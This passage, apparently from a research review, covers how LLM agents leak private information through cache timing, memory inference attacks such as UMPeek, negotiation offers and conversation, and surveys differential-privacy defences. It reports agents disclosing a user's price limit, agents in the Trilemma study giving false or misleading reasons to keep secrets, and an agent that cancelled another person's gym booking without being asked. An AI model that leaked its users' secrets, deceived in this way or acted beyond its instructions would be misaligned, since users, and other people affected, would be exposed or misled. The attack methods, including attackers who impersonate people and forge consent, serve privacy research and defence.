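With separate caches, the provider has to process the same text again for each customer. Chu and colleagues found that this delayed the first token by 8% to 39% on a model with 70 billion parameters. Several designs try to keep some of the sharing. SafeKV, by Chu and colleagues, shares a block only after a detector has classified it as harmless. *CACHEPRUNE* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) selects individual tokens to share. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) delays replies once people have tried too many continuations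 of a sensitive text. Isonomy delays every reply that reuses another user's text until it would have been ready without the cache.

| Defence | What a probe can still detect | Cost or gain in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Separate caches | Nothing from other accounts | 80% to 95% of the throughput of full sharing |
| SafeKV | Text the detector judges harmless, rightly or wrongly | Up to 2.66 times the throughput of separate caches |
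| CachePrune | Tokens the detector doesn't mark as private | First token up to 4.5 times sooner than without sharing |
| Mirage | Matches on the first few probes | Up to 1.6 times the throughput of separate caches |
| Isonomy | Almost nothing (advantage of at most 0.07) | About 98% of the throughput of full sharing |

The tests used different models and workloads, so the gains are not directly comparable. A detector for names and account numbers might also miss a price limit, since "$9,000" looks like any other price.

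Addagada proposes adding the salt only where prompts start to differ. For a 2,000-token shared template followed by 119 private tokens, this would keep an estimated 93% of the time saved by full sharing. A probe could then show that someone uses the template but not what limit they set.

Random delays are a poor alternative because an observer can average them out over several requests. In the laboratory, Sun and Xiao needed average delays of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per reply to reduce the advantage to 0.1.

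### What the 2026 proofs guarantee

*Where the Savings Go* proves that customers can't benefit from each other's stored text without receiving some information about it. A customer notices the benefit only through what the service returns, such as a faster reply, and an observer can measure the same thing. Suppose no customer within the provider's rate limits can detect a stored text with an advantage above ε. If k other accounts have the text and reply times vary within a range of R seconds, sharing it can speed up a customer's replies by at most

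R · k · ε

seconds on average. With a range of 2 seconds, five other accounts and an ε of 0.01, the most a customer can gain is 0.1 seconds. The proof replaces the text in the other accounts' requests one account at a time. Each replacement changes the probability of anything the customer might observe by at most ε, and after k replacements no shared text remains.

At an ε of zero, only the provider can benefit. Isonomy comes close to this arrangement. The reply that uses the stored text gains no time, but the provider can use the freed computing time for other requests. Its security condition is

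TV(Z_hit, Z_miss) ≤ ε

where Z_hit and Z_miss are the times at which the reply leaves with and without a match. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two cases give to any event. An observer who starts with even odds and times one reply can be right with probability at most (1 + ε)/2, or 50.5% for the chosen ε of 0.01. The highest advantage in the tests corresponds to 53.5%, compared with 99% without protection.

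The proof holds only if Isonomy accurately predicts how long the reply would have taken without the match, and the real reply is ready before its scheduled release. It covers only that reply. Other requests leak information if customers can observe each other's load, which didn't appear possible on the three live services. Some models activate different parts of their network for different text, which makes their timing harder to imitate. On one such model, probes reached an advantage of 0.71 to 0.87 until the researchers adjusted Isonomy to account for content.

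Yan and Zhang prove a different kind of limit for Mirage. An attacker who wants to recover a secret with many possible values must try many continuations of the same text, so Mirage counts these attempts and starts delaying replies before there are enough for a reliable reconstruction. It does not hide the results of the first attempts, so it protects long secrets better than a buyer's price limit. A seller who happens to test $9,000 first could learn whether that guess is right before the delays begin.

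## Trials of agents in conversation and negotiation

An observer who can't time the provider's servers or watch the buyer's network can still learn from the conversation itself. Researchers have tested how much information leaks this way, through disclosure and inference, using complete agents with memories, tools and a task.

### Inferring what an assistant remembers

Many personal assistants now condense what they know about a user into a short profile instead of consulting every old conversation. This seems to help privacy. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which storing only key facts reduced verbatim extraction of planted strings by 64% to 76%.

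But the assistant still uses the profile to make choices, and the UMPeek attack infers the profile from those choices. The attacker is someone the assistant normally deals with, such as a service provider. The attacker can send ordinary requests and see the assistant's replies and actions, but can't ask about its memory. The attacker doesn't need to know which model the assistant runs on.

In one example, the attacker asks for a restaurant suggestion without mentioning diet. The assistant leaves out places that mainly serve meat and recommends vegetarian ones. UMPeek records the hypothesis that the user is vegetarian, but doesn't guess about the user's health or ethics. It repeats the request to see whether the choice recurs. Then it asks the assistant to arrange catering, again without mentioning diet. A vegetarian menu supports the hypothesis and a meat-heavy one contradicts it. If the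 attacker had asked for meat, the menu would not be evidence either way.

Bayes' rule explains why changing the task helps the attacker. Suppose the suggested restaurants are vegetarian either because the user is vegetarian or because the best restaurants in that district are. If a vegetarian suggestion is 90% likely in both cases, repeating the request doesn't change the odds between them. But if vegetarian catering is 90% likely for a vegetarian user and 15% likely otherwise, a single catering request that yields a vegetarian menu multiplies the odds that the user is vegetarian by six.

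UMPeek tracks which hypotheses remain open and chooses each follow-up request to settle as many of them as possible, with a limit of 16 follow-ups. It accepts a claim only if at least one visible choice supports it and none contradicts it. The evidence must also recur in a later reply, unless the assistant has openly linked its choice to the user.

Li and colleagues tested UMPeek on 16,323 tasks with each of three memory systems, using an assistant running on Qwen3-14B. They scored the attack by F1, which here combines the share of the attack's claims that were right with the share of the known facts it found. UMPeek scored 0.619, and the best of seven rival attacks scored 0.100. Most of the rivals are designed to find stored text or hidden prompts or to hijack the assistant's tools, so they were poorly suited to this task. The two best rivals infer personal traits from text but do not test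 those inferences against further choices.

The choice of questions mattered far more than their number. On a smaller, balanced set of tasks, UMPeek scored 0.651, while a version that sent a fixed sequence of requests scored 0.281, with about 15 follow-ups each. The text of the first reply alone scored only 0.003. On average, 37% of the full attack's claims matched no known fact, though some of these may have been correct because the scoring program compared words rather than meanings.

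UMPeek also worked on three commercial memory services, from Google, Amazon and Mem0. With at most three requests per user, it averaged 0.500, compared with 0.180 for the best rival. The error ranges overlapped on Google's service but not on the other two. Li and colleagues used only 20 facts per service, all about invented users, after confirming that the service remembered each one. The scores therefore measure how exposed a remembered fact is, not how much of a real person's history a stranger could recover.

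The successes counted in UMPeek's score include both inferences from a service's recommendations and near-disclosures. When the attacker asked Mem0's service for lesser-known places in Iceland, the service suggested camera-friendly ones, from which UMPeek inferred an interest in travel photography. Amazon's service came close to plain disclosure when it recommended an aquarium and explained that calm aquatic environments help the user focus.

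The van seller could use the same approach by asking when the buyer wants to collect the van, then offering to fit new tyres for free if she can wait until Wednesday. If her agent picks Saturday and turns down the tyres, both choices suggest a deadline. Running her agent's model might help him judge how unusual those choices are, because an agent without a deadline might also prefer Saturday. But UMPeek got its results without that comparison.

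### How offers reveal a price limit

In an example from Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, an agent negotiates health insurance for Alice, whose limit is $3,000. It offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950. The insurer might guess that each new offer closes the same share of the remaining distance to her limit. If p is the latest offer and s₁ and s₂ are the last two increases, the offers would then approach

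limit = p + s₂² / (s₁ − s₂)

With increases of $250 and $100, this gives $3,017.

Rani trained three kinds of model on simulated negotiations with limits from $2,000 to $8,000. They estimated the limit to within $300 in 82% to 83% of cases, compared with about 10% for always guessing the average. However, the negotiator in these simulations was a formula, not a language model, and its offers rose to exactly the limit by the final round. An agent that stops short of its limit or concedes less regularly would be harder to read. (Rani's remedy is to randomise the offers.)

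*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether language models can make such inferences. In its negotiation test, TERMS-Bench, 13 models each bargained 1,800 times with a program that had a hidden limit, urgency and attitude. The program usually moved part of the remaining distance to its limit, with noise added, so its offers contained information about that limit.

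In the leading models, the error in stated beliefs stayed level or grew over ten rounds, although in theory every offer should have improved the models' estimates. Most of the measured error came from misjudging whether the program was conciliatory, neutral or aggressive.

More accurate beliefs didn't reliably lead to better deals either. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs but won 60% of the money between the two limits, while Claude Opus 4.6 won 69% with slightly less accurate ones. All the models did worse when the program's wording gave honest clues to its attitude. Zhang and colleagues think the models conceded too much in response to friendly wording.

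The researchers then gave some of the models the exact posterior, calculated from the conversation. This closed only 1% of the gap between Claude Opus 4.7's results and those of a near-optimal strategy, and 18% of the gap for both Grok 4.20 and Opus 4.6. Telling the models the program's actual limit, urgency and attitude closed 71% of the gap for Opus 4.6 and all of it for the other two.

That difference matters because simulating the buyer gives the seller only a probability for each possible limit. An agent like these might gain little from simulation unless one limit were almost certain. Newer models have since replaced all three and may handle uncertainty better.

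Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found that knowing the other side's priorities could hurt a negotiator. Two agents running on Qwen3-235B negotiated a car sale with ten terms, including price, delivery and warranty. In some runs, the seller's agent received a ranked summary of the buyer's priorities. It often identified those priorities early in its reasoning, but then tended to accommodate them. Compared with runs in which neither side had such a summary, the buyer did better and the seller did worse. The final terms depended much more on the first price proposed than on what either side valued.

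A price limit is easier to exploit than a list of priorities, because the seller can hold out for a price close to the limit. He also doesn't have to rely on his agent's judgement, because he can read the transcript himself or have an ordinary program calculate the price to ask.

### When the other side simply asks

*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) gives the example of a woman who is asking $15,000 for a car and has told her agent that she would accept $12,000. When the buyer asks for the lowest price, the agent answers, "Honestly, the seller would go as low as $12,000." It then agrees to $11,500 and adds that she seems motivated to sell. The bicycle buyer's agent in Project Deal revealed its budget in much the same way.

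Li and Shi tested 13 models on conversations of this kind. Nine usually kept their users' secrets while following their users' legitimate requests. On new scenarios, these nine leaked private information in 18% of conversations and revealed a private limit in 9%. Three other models, including the now superseded GPT-5, leaked in only 1% but wrongly refused legitimate requests in 82%.

These averages include runs with and without loyalty instructions. They also include scenarios that test something other than secrecy, so the leak rate when a buyer asks directly for the limit is probably higher. Language models judged the conversations. Three judges agreed on every case in a sample of 60, but the researchers had chosen cases with clear outcomes. Li works for Pine AI, which sells agents that negotiate on customers' behalf.

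Simulated opponents may also be easier to resist than real ones. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation*, had language models study simulated conversations and repeatedly improve the instructions for both attackers and defenders. The attackers moved from direct requests to impersonating other people and forging consent. A test with only a fixed script would miss such tactics.

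### Secrecy under pressure to explain

In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Their agents divide work for four colleagues in a simulated office. Alice and Carol have each confided to a friend that they refuse to work with Bob because of past harassment, but one of them must work with him. Another agent keeps asking for reasons.

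Agents running on the seven open-weight models disclosed the objection to Bob 71% of the time when they had no instruction about confidentiality. A general instruction not to reveal or hint at private matters reduced this to 29%, and a strict, specific one reduced it to 1%. So strict instructions work well against plain disclosure, although they made secret numbers easier to decode from several models in the tests by Fairoze and colleagues.

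Secrecy had drawbacks. Under the general instruction, 135 agents tried to keep their user away from Bob, and 107 of them gave false or misleading reasons. Only 16 of the 70 runs ended with a valid division of the work.

The 1% figure also covers only what the agents said, but Bob might guess the reason when two colleagues refuse the one task that involves him. Before posting a message, the agents usually checked whether it named Bob or an incident, but not what a reader could infer from it.

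Instructions protected some facts much better than others. Alice had told the same friend that she was unprepared for one of the tasks. Agents revealed this kind of fact 25% of the time without a confidentiality instruction and 16% under the strict one, because they considered it relevant to the work. Taraz and colleagues connect this with *ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2026), which tested conversations between agents and found that agents under attack often reveal sensitive information related to their task. The van buyer's agent might likewise withhold the $9,000 figure but mention her new job to explain why she needs the van by Sunday.

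These results come from one fictional office, with ten runs per model and setting, so the rates may be quite different elsewhere. A real incident from August 2026 inspired the design. A man asked his agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class, and the agent cancelled another member's reservation. The agent took a step its user had not asked for, as an agent also does when it invents or reveals a reason on someone's behalf, though in this case no secret leaked.

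Agents can leak private information even when nobody is trying to extract it. Li and Shi report that *MAGPIE*, a test in which agents with private information pursue a shared goal, found extensive leakage despite explicit privacy instructions.

Remarks that are harmless separately can also reveal a secret when combined, a problem that Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) studied in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*. Suppose the buyer's agent asks the seller whether the van can carry a ladder, asks a garage for an inspection by Saturday, and asks an insurer for business cover from Monday. The agent never mentions a new job or a deadline, but someone who saw all three requests could infer both. Checking each message separately would not catch the leak.

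### Leaks between cooperating agents

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) reports a leak between agents from an audit of real healthcare workflows. A scheduling agent produced a harmless appointment confirmation, but its message to a second agent contained the patient's complete medical record.

They then built 1,000 test scenarios. A typical scenario gave the agents 29 private details. The task required three of them, and passing on any of the others counted as a leak. When one agent did the whole task, its final answer leaked in 43.2% of runs. When two agents shared the work, the final answer leaked in 27.2% of runs, but their messages to each other leaked in 68.8%. Overall, 68.9% of the two-agent runs leaked something through at least one of the measured channels.

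| Model | Final answer leaked | Messages between agents leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 28.1% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 41.2% | 75.3% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 96.2% |

These figures are mainly of historical interest because the tests ran from October 2025 to January 2026, and newer models have replaced the ones in the table.

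Half of the scenarios included an attack, and El Yagoubi and colleagues partly blame the attacks for the high leak rate in messages. Their own results contradict this, since the agents shared too much by default and messages leaked in 69.3% of the runs without an attack. Errors by the automated judge are unlikely to explain the result, because a human expert confirmed 94 of 100 leaks it reported.

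The harm this does depends on who controls the second agent. If the van buyer's agent sends her whole file to a helper that drafts its emails, the seller learns nothing from that. If it sends the file to a broker's agent that also works for sellers, her limit may reach the seller before bargaining starts.

### A simulated community of agents

In *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) built an imitation of Moltbook, a Reddit-like site where AI agents post. They gave each of 2,533 agents an invented owner with about 97 personal details and let the agents post for 25 simulated days. The agents ran on GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, which OpenAI has since superseded. About 2,500 of the 111,000 posts and replies, or roughly 2%, revealed something private.

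A reply was eight times as likely to leak if the previous one had leaked (12.8% against 1.6%). Priyanshu and colleagues describe this as contagion, but the subject under discussion may explain some of it. Over 16% of posts leaked in the community for introductions, compared with under 2% in some technical ones. Replies are more likely to leak in communities where agents already talk about their owners, so leaks would cluster there even if no agent imitated another.

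The violation rate across this whole community was about 2%, so the paper's headline rate of 45.3% probably comes from a second experiment, in which one agent at a time browsed and posted in a frozen copy of the site. In most of those runs, the researchers had added popular posts that made sharing an owner's details look normal.

Priyanshu and colleagues compare the 45.3% with a rate of 19.95% for OpenAI models on *CIMemories*, the benchmark of stored memories, and conclude that social settings increase leakage. They may be right, but the tests use different tasks, and an agent that writes many posts also has more chances to leak than an assistant that completes a single request.

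The second experiment shows how much models differ in following privacy instructions. Such an instruction reduced the number of leaking posts from 2,296 to 482 for GPT-5, but only from 2,624 to 2,102 for GPT-4o. A language model counted the leaking posts by comparing each post with a complete list of the owner's details, which was available because the owners were invented. The researchers treat these counts as an upper bound. Real owners may give their agents fewer details, and may not mind sharing some of them.

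### Pairs with the same model and with different ones

If running on the same model as its counterpart helped an agent negotiate, the agent should do better against a copy of itself than against a similar agent from another company. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) covers both pairings in 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer with private information about demand bargained with a seller over a quantity and a payment.

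When both sides ran the same model, the seller's average share of the gains was 60% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 30% with Alibaba's Qwen models. Sharing the buyer's model therefore gave sellers no consistent advantage. Against the other companies' best models, Google's best model kept 48% as a seller and Qwen's kept 27%, both close to their families' averages in same-model pairs.

This suggests that sharing a model had no large effect on the division of gains, but it is weak evidence about whether secrets leaked. The same-model averages include smaller models, while the comparisons between companies use only the best ones. The models also have different bargaining styles, which could hide a small advantage from better inference. The level of patience written into the agents' instructions accounted for 90% of the explained variation in shares.

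The other trials can't settle the question. All the agents in a run of *Trilemma* use the same model, as do both negotiators in the study by Cosentino and colleagues. The opponent in TERMS-Bench is always the same program. Priyanshu and colleagues mixed three models but reported contagion only for the community as a whole.

A direct test would keep the buyer's agent and price limit fixed, show the agent's messages to equally capable readers, some running on the agent's model and others on a different one, and compare their estimates of the limit. Fairoze and colleagues made a similar comparison for secret numbers, using decoders trained on different models, but none of these negotiation trials made one for price limits.

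## What differential privacy protects

Differential privacy restricts how much a system's output can depend on the protected data, which limits what any attack can learn. Experiments can only measure the attacks that researchers have thought of, and a better attack may find more. The limit holds whatever an observer already knows, including the model's weights, so it applies equally to a seller who simulates the buyer's agent on the same model and to one who only reads the agent's messages. But each guarantee protects one kind of item, and the best-known systems protect training records, not the information in an agent's context.

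### The definition

Let D and D′ be two possible inputs that differ in one protected item. A system M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of outputs,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

At an epsilon of 0.1, the two probabilities can differ by about 11%. They can differ by a factor of 2.7 at an epsilon of 1, and by a factor of 148 at an epsilon of 5. The other number, delta, is a small allowance for outputs that break this limit. Researchers call a guarantee with a delta of zero "pure".

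Further calculation on a differentially private output cannot weaken the guarantee unless it uses the protected data again. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) calls this rule post-processing invariance. The rule applies to the seller's simulations.

What the guarantee means for the van buyer depends on which item may change between D and D′.

| Item that may change | What the guarantee hides | What it leaves open |
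|---|---|---|
| One training record | Whether the model trained on her old chat | Everything in her agent's context |
| One document in the context | Whether her agent has read the letter about the job | Facts that other documents repeat |
| The value of one secret | Whether her limit is $8,500 or $9,000 | The rest of the context |

A model could still learn about people in general even with a perfect privacy guarantee for its training records. *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (2008) compares what an observer would conclude if a person's record were in the data and if it were not, so this general knowledge does not count as a leak.

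### What epsilon means for a four-digit code

Suppose an agent's context contains a random four-digit code, and a differentially private method writes its replies, with the value of the code as the protected item. Bayes' rule multiplies an observer's odds between two codes by the ratio of their likelihoods. Pure differential privacy caps that ratio, which gives the bound on odds that *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) describes:

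posterior odds ≤ e^ε · prior odds

If N values were equally likely beforehand, the observer's best guess is right with a probability of at most

e^ε / (e^ε + N − 1)

The table applies this to the code and to a price limit that could be any multiple of $100 from $7,000 to $10,000.

| Epsilon | Four-digit code (10,000 values) | Price limit (31 values) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 3.2% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 8.3% |
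| 5 | 1.5% | 83% |
| 10 | 69% | 99.9% |

Fairoze and colleagues recovered 82% of such codes from Claude Opus 4.6, which had no such protection. An epsilon of 5 would protect a code well but would barely protect a price limit, because the seller has so few amounts to guess from.

These figures are upper bounds. A system could reach them by printing the true code with exactly that probability and a random wrong code otherwise, but most systems leak less. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual conversions from epsilon to attack success as overly pessimistic.

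Every further reply weakens the protection because it can multiply the odds by another e^ε. The epsilons therefore add up, which researchers call composition. Ten replies with an epsilon of 1 each have a total epsilon of 10, which raises the ceiling for the code from 0.03% to 69%. In practice, the replies will rarely all shift the odds in the same direction. Advanced composition uses this to give a tighter bound when the individual epsilons are small. For 100 replies at 0.1 each, simple addition gives a total of 10, while advanced composition gives about 6 with a delta of 10⁻⁵.

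A single message can also use a large budget, since it consists of many tokens. Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Generative AI Agents*, calculate how much privacy ordinary random sampling provides when an agent answers from a private database. If changing one database record alters the model's score for any token by at most Δ, a message of L tokens at temperature T has

ε ≤ 2ΔL / T

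Nothing in an ordinary model keeps Δ as small as 0.1. Even if Δ were that small, a 50-token message at temperature 1 could have an epsilon of 10. Doubling the temperature would halve epsilon but make the text more erratic.

The privacy budget must cover everything the agent does with the secret. The survey *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) calls this the main difficulty for agents and an open problem, because one session can involve many queries. If the van buyer's agent bargains with five sellers who share what they learn, all five conversations use the same budget.

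### Training a model privately

The standard method for training is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. In ordinary training, the software computes a gradient for each example in a batch, which is the direction in which the weights should move to predict that example better. It then averages the gradients and moves the weights. DP-SGD first shortens every gradient that is longer than a fixed length C, so that no example can have more than a limited effect. It then adds random noise to the sum:

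update = (1/B) · [Σ clip(gᵢ, C) + noise]

Here gᵢ is the gradient of example i and B is the batch size. The noise hides the contribution of any one example, but the model can still learn patterns that many examples share.

Google used this method to train VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, *VaultGemma*, 2025). Each of its 100,000 updates used about 518,000 text sequences. The noise for each weight had a standard deviation of 0.61 times C. This gave the model an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

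The researchers ran the standard test for verbatim extraction on about a million training samples and found no exact or near copies. Every ordinary Gemma model they tested had memorised some text.

The privacy protection considerably reduced VaultGemma's quality. It answered 11% of the general-knowledge questions in the TriviaQA test correctly, compared with 40% for the ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size. On easy school science questions, it scored 52%, compared with 71% for Gemma 3. Sinha and colleagues judged it about as useful overall as ordinary models from five years earlier.

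The guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not one person or one document. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts separately. The permitted factor applies once for each changed sequence, so epsilon for a document with seven copies could be as high as 14, with a larger delta. A buyer whose chats filled dozens of sequences would have an even weaker guarantee.

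Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, 2026) measured how differentially private fine-tuning affects factual accuracy. They used GPT-J, an old model with 6 billion parameters, because its training data are public and they could choose Wikipedia articles that were not in the training data. The privacy guarantee covered individual sequences of 512 tokens. After fine-tuning, the model wrote articles from their titles, and another model checked the claims against Wikipedia.

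| GPT-J on new AI topics | Correct claims |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.7% |
| Private, epsilon 16 | 33.8% |
| Private, epsilon 8 | 31.6% |

At an epsilon of 8, the model did no better on AI topics than before fine-tuning. Performance on science topics fell less, from 56.1% to about 53.5%, probably because the model already knew more about them. The drop on AI topics at an epsilon of 16 was not statistically significant, but human readers found more unsupported claims in the private model's articles.

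Some loss of this kind is unavoidable, since a method that hides single examples also hides facts that only one example contains. Ramesh and colleagues found that a fact had to recur several times before a privately trained model learnt it. When the models hadn't learnt a fact, they wrote false claims rather than leaving it out.

Sinha and colleagues point out that private fine-tuning also doesn't protect the data used in earlier training. If ten car dealers fine-tuned a shared model this way, the guarantee would cover their sales records but not the seller's old forum post, which the base model might already have memorised.

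None of this protects the van buyer's $9,000 limit. DP-SGD adds noise during training, and her limit was not in the training data. When her agent answers, the model processes the limit without added noise, and nothing restricts how much the reply depends on it.

### Adding privacy when the model answers

Some methods, known as private prediction, add noise to a model's answers instead of its weights. Researchers first developed them to protect training data. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani, 2026) describes the usual design, in which developers train several models on separate parts of the private data. Each record can influence only one model, so a noisy vote among the models hides that record's influence.

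A system called PMixED adapts this to text. It mixes each model's next-token probabilities with those of a public model that never saw the private data, keeps each mixture close to the public model's probabilities, and averages the mixtures. PMixED uses some of its privacy budget for every token, whereas private training uses its budget once. The more text a service has to produce within a fixed budget, the closer its output must stay to the public model's.

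In a test with GPT-2 small, PMixED kept at most 56% of the benefit of the private data, and only 1% to 3% after a million tokens. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani's own method kept 98% throughout, because it adds noise only where its models disagree. However, it offers PAC privacy, a different guarantee that assumes a distribution for the secret and does not cover the worst case.

The method can also reveal private text without revealing where it came from. In one experiment, it produced a planted string about equally often whether or not the protected part of the data contained it, so an observer who saw the string couldn't tell whether it had been in that part.

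Private in-context learning uses a similar vote to protect records in a model's context. Suppose a dealer's assistant judges an offer by comparing it with 100 past sales. The software divides the sales into 20 groups of five and asks the model once with each group. The model might favor accepting the offer in 17 cases and refusing it in 3. Replacing one customer's record can change only one of these votes, and adding noise to the counts can hide that change.

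Longer answers rarely match word for word, so the software cannot count identical answers as votes. One method turns each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, averages the vectors and adds noise. It then takes a set of answers that the model wrote without any private records and returns the one closest to the noisy average.

Researchers audit these systems with a form of membership inference. They put a distinctive record into the context in half the trials and try to tell from the output whether it was there. If they detect the record in 90% of the trials that include it and raise false alarms in 10% of the others, any pure differential privacy guarantee for the system must have an epsilon of at least ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2.

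In audits of this kind, *ContextLeak* (Choi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) found that leakage rose with epsilon, as expected. But even with an unlimited privacy budget, the answers were worse than an ordinary model's, because splitting the records and combining the answers reduced quality regardless of the noise.

In *SnapAudit*, Xia, Liu and Xiong (2025) made such audits more precise by recording the model's answers once and then simulating the noise 400,000 times. For a voting system with a claimed epsilon of 8, they measured an epsilon of at least 7.88 from the final answers alone. An attacker who can choose the question may therefore learn nearly as much as the guarantee allows.

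The audit also found errors in two published designs. One used a standard formula for Gaussian (bell-curve) noise that adds too little noise when epsilon is large. The audit measured an epsilon of 17.3 where the design claimed 16. The other, the vector-averaging method, added too little noise when all the records were in one group. In that case, the audit measured an epsilon of 12 to 13 where the design claimed 8.

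### Protecting particular words

Thareja, Nakov and colleagues (2025), in *DP-Fusion*, protect chosen words in a context instead of whole records. A program or a person first marks the sensitive words. For each new token, the model then computes two sets of probabilities, one with the marked words in its context and one without them. The software blends the two:

p = λ · p_with + (1 − λ) · p_without

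It picks the largest λ between 0 and 1 that keeps p within a set distance of p_without, and samples the token from p. Each token adds to epsilon, so longer texts have weaker guarantees.

The researchers tested this by having Qwen2.5-7B paraphrase court cases that contained names, dates and case numbers. The attacker knew the model's weights and the rest of the document, and had to choose the missing words from five candidates. The main attack scored each candidate by how well it explained the paraphrase. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts the original text, so lower values mean the paraphrase kept more information.

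| What the model paraphrased | Attacker's success | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original document | 63% | 1.03 |
| Document with the sensitive words removed | 28% | 1.46 |
| Original with DP-Fusion, strictest setting | 26% | 1.46 |
| Original with DP-Fusion, loosest setting | 29% | 1.43 |

Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. DP-Fusion and deleting the words each stopped most of the attack, and the two methods were almost equally useful. Thareja and colleagues report a larger advantage for DP-Fusion on medical texts with more sensitive words.

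The formal guarantee was much weaker than these results suggest. Epsilon ranged from 16 to 66, with a delta of 0.001, and an epsilon of 16 allows output probabilities to differ by a factor of nearly 9 million. An earlier method, DP-Prompt, needed an epsilon of more than 100,000 to produce good paraphrases, and at that level the attacker succeeded 57% of the time.

The guarantee also covers only the marked words. The buyer could mark her limit, but she would also have to mark the letter about her job and anything else that suggests how much she might pay.

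Other methods protect the context from the company that runs the model. *DP-MIND* (2026) does this for contexts of around a million tokens. It sends the external model an altered context, and a trusted local program then uses the original to repair the answer. This method would not hide the van buyer's limit from the seller, because the repaired answer can again depend on that limit.

### Why a price limit is hard to protect

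A vote can hide one customer's record because the other records still determine the answer. The van buyer has only one limit, and no other records can take its place. Her agent would have to put everything that depends on the limit into a single group, so no other group could outvote it. Choi and colleagues audited a system with one group and found that grouping added no protection beyond the noise.

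That noise would have to affect the agent's decisions. Suppose the seller asks for $8,800. The agent should accept if the limit is $9,000 and refuse if it is $8,500. If it makes the wrong choice with probability q in either case, pure differential privacy requires (1 − q)/q to be at most e^ε, and so

q ≥ 1 / (1 + e^ε)

At an epsilon of 1, the agent must choose wrongly at least 27% of the time. At 5, it can reduce its errors to 0.7%, but its answer then gives the seller odds of up to 148 to 1 on which of the two limits is real. No algorithm can let an agent act reliably on a limit without revealing something about it, because this tradeoff follows from the definition of differential privacy.

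Messages that don't depend on the limit are easier to protect. At its strictest setting, DP-Fusion generates text almost as if the marked words were absent, which would not hurt an answer about when the buyer can inspect the van. This setting should also reduce leaks through suppression, since the limit would have little influence on the text.

### Adding noise to offers

Rani tries to protect the limit itself by adding Gaussian noise to each offer. The noise is largest at the start of the negotiation, with a standard deviation of

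σₜ = σ_max · (1 − t/T)^β

in round t of T, where β controls how fast it shrinks. Rani sets σ_max to 0.25 and never lets the noise fall below 0.05. These values appear to be fractions of the $6,000 range of possible limits. With three rounds and a linear decline (β = 1), the standard deviations would then be $1,000, $500 and $300. If the noise pushes an offer above the limit, the software cuts it back to the limit.

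Without the noise, attackers could estimate about 82% of limits to within $300. The noise reduced that share to between 32% and 40%, depending on the attacker. Negotiations succeeded 90% of the time, down from 97%, and took about 1.4 times as long. The average agreed price rose from 89.0% to 90.8% of the limit. Rani counts this as a gain, but a buyer with a limit of $9,000 would pay $162 more.

The formal guarantee is very weak at these settings. Rani calculates the total epsilon as the sum of Δ/σₜ over the rounds, where Δ is the most that a change of limit can move an offer. The paper sets Δ to 1, so the guarantee compares limits as far apart as $2,000 and $8,000. With a linear decline, the sum is

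1/0.167 + 1/0.083 + 1/0.05 = 6 + 12 + 20 = 38

That allows a factor of about 3 × 10¹⁶, which rules out almost nothing.

The true figure is higher still, because Rani leaves out a factor of √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) from the standard formula for Gaussian noise. This factor is about 4.8 for a delta of 10⁻⁵, and including it gives a total of 184. Xia and colleagues showed that the standard formula itself understates the leak when epsilon is large, and an exact calculation gives about 390. Advanced composition, which Rani suggests would lower the total, helps only when the epsilon of each round is small. If every round had an epsilon of 6, simple addition would give 18, while Rani's version of advanced composition would give about 158.

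The guarantee is more useful for limits that are close together. For two limits that differ by $300, Δ is 0.05. Rani's formula then gives an epsilon of 1.9, and the exact calculation gives about 5.

Even that guarantee does not apply to the system Rani tested. The theorem assumes that the software caps offers at a public ceiling, but in the experiments it capped them at the private limit. This uses the protected value again, so the post-processing rule no longer applies. Rani acknowledges the gap and recommends a public ceiling for real use.

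By the paper's formulas, the last-round offer equals the limit before the software adds noise. Half the time, the noise would push the offer above the limit, and the software would cut it back to exactly the limit. Another 34% of offers would be less than $300 below it. A seller who took a last-round offer as the limit would therefore be within $300 about 84% of the time, which is as good as the attackers' results without noise.

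The lower success rates in the experiment may therefore be due more to the attackers than to the defence. The main attackers had trained only on negotiations without noise. Another attacker that adapted to the noise did little better, with a 34% success rate, though it may have seen few last-round offers if most negotiations ended earlier.

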